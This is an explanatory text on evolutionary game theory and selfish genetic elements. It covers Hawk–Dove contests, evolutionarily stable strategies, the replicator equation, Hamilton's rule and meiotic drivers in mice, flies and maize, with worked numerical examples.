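In 1975, J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves pointed out a more serious oversight, and Maynard Smith and Parker acknowledged that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also evolutionarily stable with the same five strategies.

In the published scores, a rare Hawk among Bullies scores 74.6 to their 41.5, and a rare Bully among Hawks also outscores them. Each therefore spreads when it is rare, and they do equally well, averaging 20.4, when Hawks make up about 58 per cent of the population. In that population a Mouse would score 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator about 13.6 and a Retaliator about 11.4, so none of them can invade.

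Selection between individuals can therefore lead to restraint, as Maynard Smith and Price had set out to show, but with the same weapons and scores it can also lead to a population in which most animals fight all-out. The outcome depends on how the ancestral population behaved. Animals in the Hawk and Bully population average less than the 29.0 that Retaliators score among themselves, but a rare Retaliator cannot spread there because it almost never meets another.

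### Hawks and Doves

Maynard Smith and Parker also analysed a simpler contest with only two strategies. A Hawk escalates until it suffers an injury or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. The winner gains a prize V and an injured animal loses C. (Their own symbol for the injury cost was D.)

Let V = 1 and C = 4, so that winning adds one expected offspring and an injury takes away four. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning or being the one that gets hurt, and two Doves each have an even chance of winning without a fight. The payoffs to the strategy on the left are:

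| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1.5 | V = 1 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 0.5 |

Neither strategy is stable alone. A Hawk among Doves gains 1 while they gain 0.5, and a Dove among Hawks gains nothing while they lose 1.5. If a share *p* of the population are Hawks, the average payoffs are:

- Hawk: −1.5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2.5*p*
- Dove: 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.5*p*

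These are equal when *p* = 1/4, and each type then gains 0.375 offspring. If the share of Hawks rises to 0.3, a Hawk gains only 0.25 and a Dove 0.35, so the share falls back. If it drops to 0.2, a Hawk gains 0.5 and a Dove 0.4, so the share rises again. In general, the stable share is V/C when C is greater than V. If the prize adds more offspring than an injury takes away, escalating is always the better strategy.

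In the stable mixture, either a quarter of the animals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove, or every animal escalates in a quarter of its contests. In the second case the ESS is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each course of action. Every strategy gains 0.375 against it, so its stability depends on condition 2. If a mutant escalates with probability *r*, the difference E(I, J) − E(J, J) is 2(1/4 − *r*)², which is positive unless *r* = 1/4.

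The animals' average gain is 0.5 − 2*p*², which is highest when there are no Hawks, so the stable mixture is not the best one for them. The London Review of Books also noted that each animal does worse at the ESS than it would in a population of Doves, but that selection cannot maintain that population because Hawks would invade it.

An ESS is stable only against the alternatives that the biologist has considered, and adding one more can overturn the result. Suppose one animal in each contest arrived first, each is first equally often, and arriving first does not help it win. A new strategy is to escalate as the owner, the animal that arrived first, and give way as the intruder. Two animals that use this strategy never fight each other, and each gains 0.5 on average. Against them, a Hawk averages −0.25 and a Dove 0.25, so the new strategy is an ESS. The mixture with a quarter Hawks is no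 longer an ESS, because the new strategy and the mixture both gain 0.375 against the mixture, but against the new strategy, the new strategy gains 0.5 and the mixture only 0.125.

Some animals seem to settle contests by ownership. Males of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* occupy hilltops in California, and a newcomer normally retreats when the occupant challenges it. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, so that each became an owner. When he released them together, they fought for a long time and damaged each other before one withdrew.

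### What the payoffs leave out

A payoff of zero in the Hawk–Dove table means that the contest makes no difference to how many offspring an animal leaves. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore add a constant K, the number of offspring an animal would expect apart from the contest, to each strategy's average payoff. If K = 5, Hawks and Doves at the stable share each leave 5.375 offspring on average. The constant is necessary because a negative payoff would otherwise imply a negative number of offspring. K is the same for every strategy, so it affects how fast their shares change but not which strategy is stable.

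Maynard Smith showed how easily the baseline can cause confusion. He considered contests in which neither animal can hurt the other and the more persistent one wins a prize worth V. Both animals use time and energy in displaying, and each has a limit to how much it will spend. No fixed limit is stable, because an animal with a slightly higher one would win every time, and once limits are high enough an animal does better by giving up immediately. In the stable solution, limits vary between contests or between animals, and a limit of *x* has probability density (1/V)e^(−*x*/V). When two such animals meet, each wins half the time, which is worth V/2, and spends an average of V/2 before one gives up, so their average gain is zero.

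Maynard Smith argued that, in a contest over food, V is only the energy the loser must spend to find a similar piece elsewhere. If V were all the energy in the food, animals would use up everything they ate in competing for it and would starve. By the same reasoning, V is two chicks for a bird that would raise five in one territory and three in the next best place.

The ESS conditions also depend on how offspring inherit strategies. In the simplest models every strategy breeds true, as in an asexual species, and the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for stability. If mixed strategies cannot breed true, a population can reach a mixed ESS only if it contains animals with different fixed strategies. When there are more than two fixed strategies, Maynard Smith and Parker found that condition 2 is a good indicator of stability but does not guarantee it.

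Sexual inheritance can prevent a population from reaching the ESS. Suppose winning the prize adds 3 to an animal's payoff and injury subtracts 4, so that the stable share of Hawks is three quarters, and that an animal is a Hawk only if it has two different alleles of a particular gene. When animals mate at random, no more than half of each generation can have two different alleles, so Hawks cannot exceed half the population. At that point Hawks gain an average of 1.25 and Doves 0.75, but the share of Hawks cannot rise, because half the offspring of two Hawks inherit two copies of the same allele and are Doves. Maynard Smith and Parker had no general result for sexual inheritance, but their simulations suggested that a population will come as close to the ESS as its genetics allow.

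Riechert and Hammerstein were more confident. They reported that sexual and asexual models gave similar results for games with two strategies, although stable mixtures of more than two remained a problem. They also argued that the method is useful because biologists can apply it without knowing the genes behind a trait. This is a reasonable defence, since biologists rarely know those genes, but ignoring them means that an ESS shows the direction of selection and not necessarily where the population ends up.

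Both conditions assume that animals meet at random. If opponents are often relatives, counting only each animal's own offspring leaves out the copies of its genes that its opponent carries.

### Estimating payoffs in the field

Counting a wild animal's offspring over its lifetime is hard, and it is even harder to work out how many of them resulted from one contest. So field biologists usually measure something they expect to rise and fall with the number of offspring.

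Parker measured payoffs in matings in his studies of the dung fly *Scatophaga stercoraria*. Females come to cow pats to lay their eggs, and fewer arrive as a pat gets stale. A male can wait at an ageing pat or look for a fresh one, and the better choice depends on what other males do. If most leave early, a male that stays can mate with all the females that arrive late, but if most stay, a male does better by leaving. Parker found that males that stayed for different lengths of time could expect the same number of matings, as they should at a mixed ESS. Their departure times also followed the distribution that Maynard Smith had derived for contests of persistence.

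This test requires only that the number of offspring per mating, whatever it is, be the same for males that leave early and males that leave late. If females that came to stale pats laid fewer eggs, males that mated equally often could still have different payoffs.

The predictions do not always hold. Females of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* can either dig a burrow or enter an existing one, risking a fight if its owner is still using it. Riechert and Hammerstein report that a model with a mixed ESS fitted the data from one population but not from another, which was apparently not at an ESS.

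For their imaginary desert shrubs, Riechert and Hammerstein assumed that seed production is proportional to water uptake. Shallow roots collect surface water, which shallow-rooted neighbours must share, while deep roots reach a separate supply that is enough for both plants. If a shallow-rooted plant gets 10 units of water when it does not share and a deep-rooted plant gets 6, the ESS is for 80 per cent of plants to grow shallow roots. Every plant then gets 6 units on average. If only 40 per cent grew shallow roots, the average would be 6.8, but shallow-rooted plants would average 8, so their type would spread.

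An exact count of offspring can fail to measure the payoff. Suppose a population has two females for every male, and all mothers have the same number of young. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has twice as many offspring as the average female. A mother who has only sons will then have, on average, twice as many grandchildren as a mother who has only daughters. This advantage disappears only when the sexes are equally common, and an equal sex ratio is the ESS if sons and daughters take the same resources to produce. A biologist who counted only children would find no difference between the mothers, so models of the sex ratio count grandchildren.

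## How payoffs change the share of each type

The ESS conditions identify states where a population can remain stable under selection, but not how it reaches them. Explaining that requires a rule for how the share of each type changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) supplied one in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that an individual keeps one strategy for life, that its offspring use the same strategy, and that each type multiplies at a rate equal to its current payoff.

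### From births to shares

The Hawks and Doves show the rule at work. As before, the prize adds one expected offspring and an injury takes away four. Let the baseline K now be 3, and let 10 per cent of the animals be Hawks. A Hawk gains 0.75 on average and a Dove 0.45, so a Hawk leaves 3.75 offspring and a Dove 3.45. (On paper, an injured animal would leave −1. The low baseline only makes the changes easier to see, and all the averages are positive.)

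A population of 100 Hawks and 900 Doves therefore produces 375 young Hawks and 3,105 young Doves. Hawks make up 375 of the 3,480 young, or about 10.8 per cent. If each generation replaces the last, their share reaches 17.5 per cent after ten generations and 22.2 per cent after twenty, and it keeps rising towards 25 per cent. In each generation, a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its average number of offspring per individual and divided by the average for the whole population.

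When births and deaths happen continuously, the same reasoning gives a differential equation:

1. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals of type i, and fᵢ the rate at which each of them adds new ones, after subtracting deaths. Then dnᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ.
2. Let N be the total population and xᵢ = nᵢ/N the share of type i. Adding up all the types gives dN/dt = f̄N, where f̄ = Σxⱼfⱼ is the average rate.
3. A share is one number divided by another, so by the quotient rule dxᵢ/dt = (dnᵢ/dt)/N − (nᵢ/N)(dN/dt)/N = fᵢxᵢ − f̄xᵢ.

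The result is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type's share grows if its payoff is above the average and shrinks if it is below. For a share *p* of Hawks, the right-hand side is *p*(1 − *p*)(0.5 − 2*p*), which is 0.027 when *p* is 0.1. With separate generations, dividing 0.027 by the average number of offspring, 3.48, gives the rise of 0.8 percentage points. The baseline K affects only the divisor, so with K = 5 the first rise would be about 0.5 points.

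Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, credit Taylor and Jonker with introducing the equation, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund with naming it in 1983. Versions of it had already appeared in population genetics and chemistry. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, took the word "replicator" from Dawkins and listed four fields that had independently arrived at the same mathematics: the study of alleles in a gene pool, of competing species, of self-copying molecules and of animal behaviour. The equation covers all four because it contains only shares and rates of multiplication. It has no term for a carrier, so it applies to Eigen's bare molecules as well as to Hawks.

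### Resting points and stable strategies

A population is at rest when all the types in it have the same payoff. A population of only Doves is at rest because it has no Hawks to multiply, but a single mutant Hawk ends this. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, call such a point a source, because the shares move away from it after the slightest disturbance. The ESS, with 25 per cent Hawks, is also a resting point, but the population returns to it after any disturbance that leaves some animals of each type. Taylor and Jonker noted that with only two strategies, being an ESS is equivalent to being a stable resting point.

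The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes the fit between the two ideas as at best imperfect when there are three or more strategies. In rock–paper–scissors with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, equal shares of the three strategies are a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS, and under the replicator equation the population circles around them for ever.

If a tie slightly reduces both players' payoffs, the equal mixture becomes an ESS. Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from some borderline cases, a population close to an ESS returns to it when change is continuous. When generations are separate, it may not return. Each generation, the population moves in the direction selection favoured at the start of that generation, even though that direction changes as the shares change, so it can overshoot. Whether it returns can then depend on the baseline number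 of offspring. If a tie reduces each player's payoff by 0.1, a population with a baseline of 3 spirals away from the ESS, and one with a baseline of 6 spirals in towards it.

A resting point can also be stable without being an ESS. In an example by Taylor and Jonker, a population rests with its three strategies in the ratio 15:11:9. A small group arrives that uses only the first two strategies, in the ratio 18:17. Its members do slightly better on average than the residents, so by the ESS definition the group can invade. However, when members of the group meet each other, those with the second strategy receive about twice the payoff of those with the first. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy rather than the group's ratio, so the ratio changes, the group loses its advantage, and the population eventually returns to its original ratio.

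The group could keep its advantage only if its more successful members gave some of their gains to the others. The result would also be different if every animal inherited a mixed strategy and passed it on whole. An animal that used the first two strategies with probabilities 18/35 and 17/35 would then have offspring that did the same, and this type would spread. A combination can therefore have an advantage on average and still fail to spread, because selection can accumulate the advantage only if something copies the combination.

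### What a type's interest amounts to

Spreading is in a type's interest if fᵢ − f̄ is positive. This difference measures success relative to the average, so a type's share can grow while its numbers fall. Suppose a famine kills 80 per cent of the young of each type in the first generation. Of the 375 young Hawks, 75 survive, and of the 3,105 young Doves, 621 survive. The number of Hawks falls from 100 to 75, but their share rises to 10.8 per cent.

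The equation also cannot represent foresight, because it contains only current payoffs. Hawks spread from 10 to 25 per cent of the population because a Hawk has more offspring than a Dove at every point before 25 per cent, even though the spread lowers the average number of offspring from 3.75 to 3.375 for Hawks and from 3.45 to 3.375 for Doves.

Selection does raise the average payoff in some games. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that this happens whenever both players always receive the same payoff. The classical model of alleles with fixed effects on survival has this form, so average fitness rises in that model. The Hawk–Dove game does not, because one animal gains the prize at the other's expense.

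A type's interest also doesn't involve any preference. People would welcome a rise of 100 in every payoff, but under the replicator equation the shares would change exactly as before, because the average would rise by 100 too. A strategy that nobody uses keeps a share of zero, however well it would do. Hofbauer and Sigmund contrast this with a model of more sophisticated players, who work out the best reply to what others are doing and can adopt a strategy that is new to the population.

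### Selfish learners that die out

Because success is relative to the whole population, a type can do at least as well as every partner it meets and still disappear. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found this in a model of how people learn to play. Two players meet many times, and in each round, each can pay 1 to give the other 2, or pay nothing. Both do well if both give, but each saves 1 in any round by not giving.

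A player's strategy is a set of probabilities of giving, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. From time to time, a player considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopts it if it would increase the learner's own payoff. A player who uses the alternative rule, whom one might call a team learner, mostly tries to increase the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close together, and to reduce the gap when they are far apart.

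Two selfish learners usually ended up giving nothing, and only about 6 per cent of pairs settled on both giving. Most pairs with one team learner ended up cooperating. If neither player gives at first, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner starts giving occasionally to raise the total. It can then learn to give more often after its partner has given, to the point where giving raises the partner's own payoff. The selfish partner learns to give for that reason.

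McAvoy and colleagues next let the learning rules themselves compete under the replicator equation. Some invented payoffs show how this works:

| | Partner is a selfish learner | Partner is a team learner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Team learner | 0.9 | 1 |

When the two kinds meet, the selfish learner earns 0.95 and the team learner 0.9. The replicator equation, however, compares the average payoff of each type across the whole population. When nearly everyone is a selfish learner, a selfish learner typically earns 0.1 and a rare team learner earns 0.9. When nearly everyone is a team learner, a rare selfish learner earns 0.95 and a team learner earns 1. Team learners earn more on average at every stage, so selfish learners die out even though they never earn less than their partners.

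In the simulations, the result depended on how long the players had to learn. Selfish learning won if the payoffs counted after fewer than about 20 opportunities to change strategy, and team learning took over after about 60. Once the players had finished learning, team learning could spread from a starting share of one in a thousand.

The result does not hold for every game. In some games, selfish learners already reach the highest possible average payoff, though they may share it unequally. Team learners cannot invade in these games because the equation does not depend on how evenly a type's payoffs are spread. McAvoy and colleagues tuned the team learner's tolerance of inequality separately for each game, which gives team learning an advantage, although they report similar results with one setting for all games.

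In this model, "selfish" describes what a learner tries to maximise, which is close to its everyday meaning. In Dawkins's sense, the labels would be reversed when team learning wins. Team learning would then be the selfish replicator because it increases its own copies at its rival's expense, even though the people who use it care about fairness.

### The same equation from imitation

A learning rule can spread because its users have more children or because other people take it up. Taylor and Jonker allowed for both possibilities, and Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a simple form of imitation leads to the same equation as reproduction.

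Suppose that each person occasionally looks at one other person at random. If the other person earns more, the observer switches to that person's tactic with a probability of *k* times the difference in earnings. Otherwise the observer changes nothing. Consider two tactics i and j, where i earns more:

1. In a fraction xᵢxⱼ of all observations, a user of j looks at a user of i. A proportion *k*(fᵢ − fⱼ) of these observers switch, and nobody moves from i to j.
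2. Tactic i therefore gains *k*xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ) from tactic j. If i earns less than j, the same expression is negative and gives its loss.
3. The shares add up to 1, so adding up the gains and losses against all the other tactics gives *k*xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the replicator equation again, with *k* setting the speed. Suppose 1,000 people bargain over prices. One hundred bargain aggressively and earn 0.75, and 900 bargain gently and earn 0.45. If everyone looks at one other person and *k* is 1, 90 gentle bargainers see an aggressive one and 30 per cent of them switch. These 27 people raise the aggressive share from 10 to 12.7 per cent. The mixture of tactics has changed without anyone being born or dying.

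In *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, Schlag (1998) argued that people with little memory, who can watch one other person between choices, can do no better than imitate in proportion to the difference in earnings. But people may well use other rules, perhaps copying anyone who earns more, however small the difference. The table compares the two rules after everyone has looked at one other person once, with *k* = 0.1 for the proportional rule.

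| Tactic | Earnings | Share at first | Share after proportional copying | Share after copying anyone who earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 17.8% | 19% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 29.4% | 45% |
| C | 1 | 60% | 52.8% | 36% |

Tactic B's share falls under the first rule and grows by half under the second, although its users earn 2 in both cases. The first rule is proportional, so B's share falls because 2 is below the average of 2.2. The second rule ignores the size of differences in earnings, and B's share grows because the people who earn less than its users outnumber those who earn more. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe this as the difference between beating the mean and beating the median.

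If people copied others at random, on average as many would switch from A to B as from B to A, so A's large earnings would not help it spread. If they copied whoever was most talked about, that person's tactic would spread even if it made its users poorer.

A tactic's payoff to its carrier is therefore a different quantity from the number of copies it leaves, and a copying rule connects the two. The connection is easy to overlook in the model of births because the payoff is the number of offspring, and each offspring carries a copy. With imitation, the payoff may be money or comfort, while a new copy is a person who has switched to the tactic. This is why Hofbauer and Sigmund insist that a model may have to specify how strategies spread as well as what they earn. They also expect real learning to be considerably more complicated than either of these rules.

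### Payoff, growth rate and fitness

Even in biology, a payoff is not a number of copies. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, point out that game theorists sometimes use "fitness" for the average payoff, which is a growth rate in the replicator equation. They define a type's fitness as the factor by which its numbers multiply in a given period, and its growth rate as the natural logarithm of that factor. A type whose numbers stay constant has a fitness of 1 and a growth rate of 0. Unlike a payoff or a growth rate, fitness can't be negative.

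There is more than one way to convert the Hawk–Dove payoffs of 0.75 for Hawks and 0.45 for Doves into fitness. Adding them to a baseline of 3 gives fitnesses of 3.75 and 3.45, and the Hawk share rises from 10 to 10.8 per cent in one generation. Treating them as growth rates over one generation gives fitnesses of e^0.75 = 2.12 and e^0.45 = 1.57, and the Hawk share rises from 10 to 13.0 per cent. Both methods give a population that stops changing at 25 per cent Hawks, where equal payoffs give equal fitnesses, but the number of copies each type makes before then depends on the conversion.

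Bettencourt and colleagues also want to redefine fitness. They object that explaining a type's reproduction by its fitness is circular if fitness just means having reproduced. They instead treat a type's traits as a forecast of its environment, and make fitness proportional to the probability that the forecast gives to the conditions that occur. This definition suits types that each do well in different conditions, but it is awkward for a type that outbreeds its rival in all conditions. The probabilities in any forecast must add up to 1, so no forecast can give a higher probability than another to every possible outcome.

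Their distinction between fitness and growth rate is useful without that proposal, particularly when conditions vary. In one of their examples, a type doubles its numbers in good years and halves them in bad years. If both happen equally often, its average fitness is 1.25, yet its numbers are unchanged after one good year and one bad year. A rival that multiplies by 1.1 every year grows by 21 per cent over the same two years. So when good and bad years affect all members of a type together, the type with the higher average growth rate outnumbers the other in the long run, even if the other has the higher expected number of offspring in any single year.

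## When a gene gains and its carrier loses

In the Hawk–Dove game, an animal's payoff is its own offspring, and every offspring carries a copy of its parent's strategy. A type can therefore gain copies only if its carriers have more young. In real populations, however, an animal's relatives carry copies of many of its genes, so a gene can gain through a relative while its carrier loses. And in a sexual species, a parent passes on only half of its genes to each offspring, so a gene that gets into more than half of the sperm or eggs can spread even if its carriers have fewer young.

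### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton worked out in 1964 when an allele for helping relatives will spread. Suppose that the help costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the relative *b* more. The allele spreads if

*rb* > *c*

where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals. For a rare allele, *r* is the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of it from the same ancestor as the helper. This is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

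The rule comes from counting copies of the allele. Suppose a helper with one copy gives up one offspring so that her sister can raise three more. The lost offspring would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting the allele. The sister has a 1/2 chance of carrying it, so each of her extra offspring has a 1/4 chance of inheriting it. On average, the allele loses 0.5 copies and gains 0.75, so it spreads.

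Relatedness depends on how much more likely than average the recipient of help is to carry the helper's allele, rather than on the fraction of DNA the two animals share, which is very high for any two members of a species. If nine tenths of a population carry an allele, a stranger probably carries it too, but helping strangers at random leaves its share at nine tenths. Gardner and Welch (2011), in *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, therefore define relatedness as the slope of the line that best predicts the recipient's genes from the helper's. A slope of 1/2 means that one extra copy in the helper predicts half an extra copy in the recipient.

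### When a runt should give up

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins applied this reasoning to the runt of a litter. A runt with a fair chance of surviving should compete for milk. But as it weakens, it benefits less from the milk, and Dawkins concluded that it should give up once it would gain less than half as much as its siblings would.

Suppose some milk would raise the runt's chance of survival by 0.1 if the runt drank it, or let 0.3 more of its siblings survive on average if they drank it. An allele that makes the runt give up would lose 0.1 copies in the runt and gain 0.15 in its siblings, so it would do better than an allele for fighting on. If the milk raised the runt's chance of survival by 0.2 instead, the allele for fighting on would do better.

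The mother's threshold is different because she is equally related to all her young. She leaves the most descendants by feeding whichever of them benefit most, so she should abandon the runt as soon as the milk is worth less to it than to the others. If the milk is worth 0.2 to the runt and 0.3 to the others, selection on mothers favours letting the runt die, while selection on runts favours resisting. If it is worth only 0.1 to the runt, there is no conflict.

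Dawkins added that a runt past this point should preferably let its litter-mates or parents eat it. He deduced this from the theory, but the pupae of one ant species do something close to it. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) infected pupae of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* with a deadly fungus. Adult workers tear such pupae from their cocoons, bite them and disinfect them, killing them before the fungus can spread. The researchers wanted to know whether the workers merely detect the disease or the pupae signal it.

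Infected worker pupae produced more of two waxy compounds on their skin, but only when adult workers were present. Their immune genes became more active whether or not workers were there, so the compounds were not simply a by-product of the immune response. When the researchers coated healthy pupae with extract from signalling ones, workers unpacked them more often than pupae coated with a control extract. (For worker pupae this difference only just passed the usual statistical threshold, in a one-sided test.)

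Queen pupae did not signal, but they also had much less reason to, because they controlled the infection. The amount of fungus in them fell almost threefold between the middle and the end of the experiment. The difference between workers and queens fits Hamilton's rule. A fatally infected worker pupa gives up almost no reproduction by signalling, since it would not have reproduced even if healthy, whereas a queen pupa that recovers may found a colony. But Dawson and colleagues did not measure *b* and *c*, and it is unknown whether a queen pupa would signal if the fungus overwhelmed it.

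Biologists often describe such cases using the organism's inclusive fitness, which is the number of offspring it has without help, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, multiplied by their relatedness to it. A dying worker pupa can increase its inclusive fitness by getting itself killed. Dawkins suggested, "only half facetiously", that inclusive fitness is whatever an organism appears to maximise when selection is really maximising gene survival. With fair inheritance, descriptions based on inclusive fitness and gene survival usually agree. A gene for giving up reduces the runt's chances of survival without reducing its inclusive fitness.

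The rule has been fiercely disputed. Birch and Okasha (2015) recount how Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked the theory of kin selection in 2010, and how 137 biologists signed a rebuttal the next year. Part of the difficulty is defining *b* and *c* when effects do not simply add up. If two sisters who both help achieve more than twice as much as one, the value of helping depends on how common helpers are. The rule still holds very generally if *b* and *c* are defined as average effects in the current population, but they must then be recalculated whenever the population changes. The runt's case avoids this problem because the allele is rare and the gains and losses add up.

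### Genes that take more than half

Under fair inheritance, each of a carrier's two alleles gets into half of its sperm or eggs. Geneticists call a gene a driver if it gets into more than half, at the expense of the alternative allele. They call the process meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs.

Let a driver enter a fraction *k* of its carrier's sperm or eggs, and let it reduce the number of the carrier's offspring by a fraction *s*. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. Whether it spreads then follows from a count of copies:

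1. In a population of constant size, the average animal is a parent of two offspring.
2. An ordinary allele reaches half of them, so one copy leaves 2 × 1/2 = 1 copy.
3. A driver's carrier has 2(1 − *s*) offspring, and a fraction *k* of them inherit the driver, so one copy leaves 2*k*(1 − *s*) copies.
4. The driver spreads if 2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1.

With *k* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, the result is 1.26. The driver becomes about ten times as common in ten generations, although its carriers have 30 per cent fewer young than other animals. An allele that reduced the number of young by the same amount but was inherited fairly would leave 0.7 copies and disappear. Even a driver that reaches every offspring cannot spread if it reduces its carriers' number of young by more than half.

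Many drivers work in only one sex. If a driver works only in males and only male carriers lose young, female carriers leave 1 copy each and the average is (1.26 + 1)/2 = 1.13. The driver still spreads, but more slowly. If female carriers also lose 30 per cent of their young, the average is (1.26 + 0.7)/2 = 0.98, and the driver dies out.

A driver that kills rival sperm gains only if the surviving sperm fertilise some of the eggs that the dead ones would have reached. If it destroys all the sperm without it and the male's offspring fall by half as a result, then *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, and the driver leaves exactly one copy, as an ordinary allele would.

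### Drivers in mice, flies and maize

*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reviews drivers in plants, fungi, insects and mammals. Three examples show how strong transmission can be and how far each driver has spread. The fruit fly figures come from *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025).

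| Driver | Share of offspring that inherit it from a carrier with one copy | Main costs | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* haplotype, house mouse | 90–100% from males | two copies kill the embryo or make males sterile | 0–30% of mice in a population |
| Segregation Distorter, fruit fly | up to 100% from males | lower male fertility, harmful mutations | under 10% in each population |
| Abnormal chromosome 10, maize | 70–83% from the female side | two copies reduce seeds and pollen viability | about 6% of maize lines |

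The *t* haplotype is a group of linked genes that takes up about a third of mouse chromosome 17. Four large inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome, prevent crossing-over from breaking it up. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, a male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm carrying *t* and sperm carrying the normal chromosome, written +, but a poison impairs the tails of the + sperm. The *t* sperm have an antidote. Female carriers pass *t* to half of their young, as with any other gene.

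Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured how *t* affects fertility by crossing laboratory-bred descendants of wild Swiss mice. When both parents carried *t*, litters were 40 per cent smaller at birth, with about four pups instead of seven. In a second experiment, they examined the scars embryos leave in the womb and found that the missing young had implanted and then died. They found no other loss of fertility from *t*.

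One would expect a loss of about this size. If 90 per cent of the father's fertilising sperm and half the mother's eggs carry *t*, 45 per cent of embryos get two copies. The measured loss was slightly smaller, and Lindholm and colleagues also found signs that the eggs of carrier females are biased towards + sperm.

The lethal effect hardly matters while *t* is rare, because carriers seldom mate with one another, but it limits the spread as *t* becomes common. If death with two copies were the only harm, and males transmitted *t* to a fraction *k* of their young, the share of carriers would settle at 1 − √((1 − *k*)/*k*). For *k* = 0.9 this is two thirds. A fifth of all embryos would then die in every generation, and selection would not reduce that fraction.

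Real populations have far fewer carriers than that, so *t* must have other disadvantages. Competition between the sperm of different males is a likely one. *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* reports that a male with *t* fathers very few of the young when the female also mates with a normal male. With *k* = 0.9, *t* can spread only if male carriers lose less than about 44 per cent of their offspring, and frequent sperm competition could easily make them lose more.

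### Why a strong driver can stay rare

The fruit fly's Segregation Distorter, or *SD*, has an even greater advantage in transmission. Its main component is an incomplete duplicate of the gene *RanGAP*. *SD* kills sperm that carry a long run of the repeated DNA sequence *Responder*, which *SD* chromosomes lack. Chang and colleagues crossed flies with a strong *SD* chromosome to 90 inbred strains from North Carolina. When *SD* was paired with a sensitive chromosome and no genes suppressed the drive, every offspring inherited *SD*.

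They wanted to know why *SD* is nevertheless rare. Suppressors were a better explanation than widespread loss of the target sequence, because only two strains seemed to have too few repeats for *SD* to work. According to the paper's summary, 52 of the 90 strains carried suppressors. The detailed results give a higher figure, with 74 of the 88 sensitive strains reducing transmission to below 90 per cent in crosses that included each strain's own X chromosome.

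A gene elsewhere in the genome can also benefit by disabling *SD*, since this can roughly double its carrier's number of offspring. Males with *SD* and one strong suppressor had 225 offspring on average, while males with *SD* but no strong suppressor had 104.

The same figures suggest that killing sperm can gain *SD* very little, since in this experiment *SD* left fewer copies when it killed its rivals. With the suppressor, about 55 per cent of offspring typically inherited *SD*, which makes about 124 copies per male. Without the suppressor, all 104 offspring per male inherited it. But each male spent twelve days with two females, and a male that mates less often may have sperm to spare, so the result could be different in the wild.

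Chang and colleagues think suppressors and *SD*'s other disadvantages together probably explain its rarity. They also note that suppressors are common in Texas, where *SD* is absent, so *SD* may not be the only reason suppressors spread. Researchers still don't fully understand how *SD* kills sperm. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) links the killing to RNA made from the target sequence.

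Suppressors help explain why most bodies work well despite such conflicts. Any gene that is not inherited along with the driver can gain by restoring its carrier's fertility, and such genes far outnumber drivers. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* models this contest and concludes that genes will usually distort traits only slightly, if at all. The evidence for suppressors includes drivers that show up only when biologists cross different populations or species, because the offspring inherit the driver without its usual suppressor.

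Drivers may therefore be more common than they appear. Presgraves and colleagues point out that a driver also becomes invisible when it reaches every member of a population, because it then has no alternative left to displace. Most known drivers have conspicuous effects, such as litters of one sex.

Biologists can also engineer such effects. In *Female- or male-biased offspring generated by targeted distortion of sex chromosome transmission*, Bauer, Koch and colleagues (2025) used part of the *t* system to make mice that have mostly daughters or mostly sons. *t* itself is on chromosome 17, which has no role in determining sex, so the transmission bias evidently comes from the sequence and can be moved with it.

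### Selfish DNA

A gene can also gain by making extra copies of itself within a genome. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places on the chromosomes. If a rare element adds one new copy in a fraction *t* of its carriers and reduces their offspring by a fraction *s*, each copy leaves (1 + *t*)(1 − *s*) copies on average. When *t* is 0.05, the element can spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by almost 5 per cent.

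The botanist Gunnar Östergren had described the principle in 1945. Some plants have extra chromosomes that seem to do nothing for the plant, and he wrote that these "need only be useful to themselves". The idea reached a wide audience in 1980, when *Nature* published two papers together, one by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and the other by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza.

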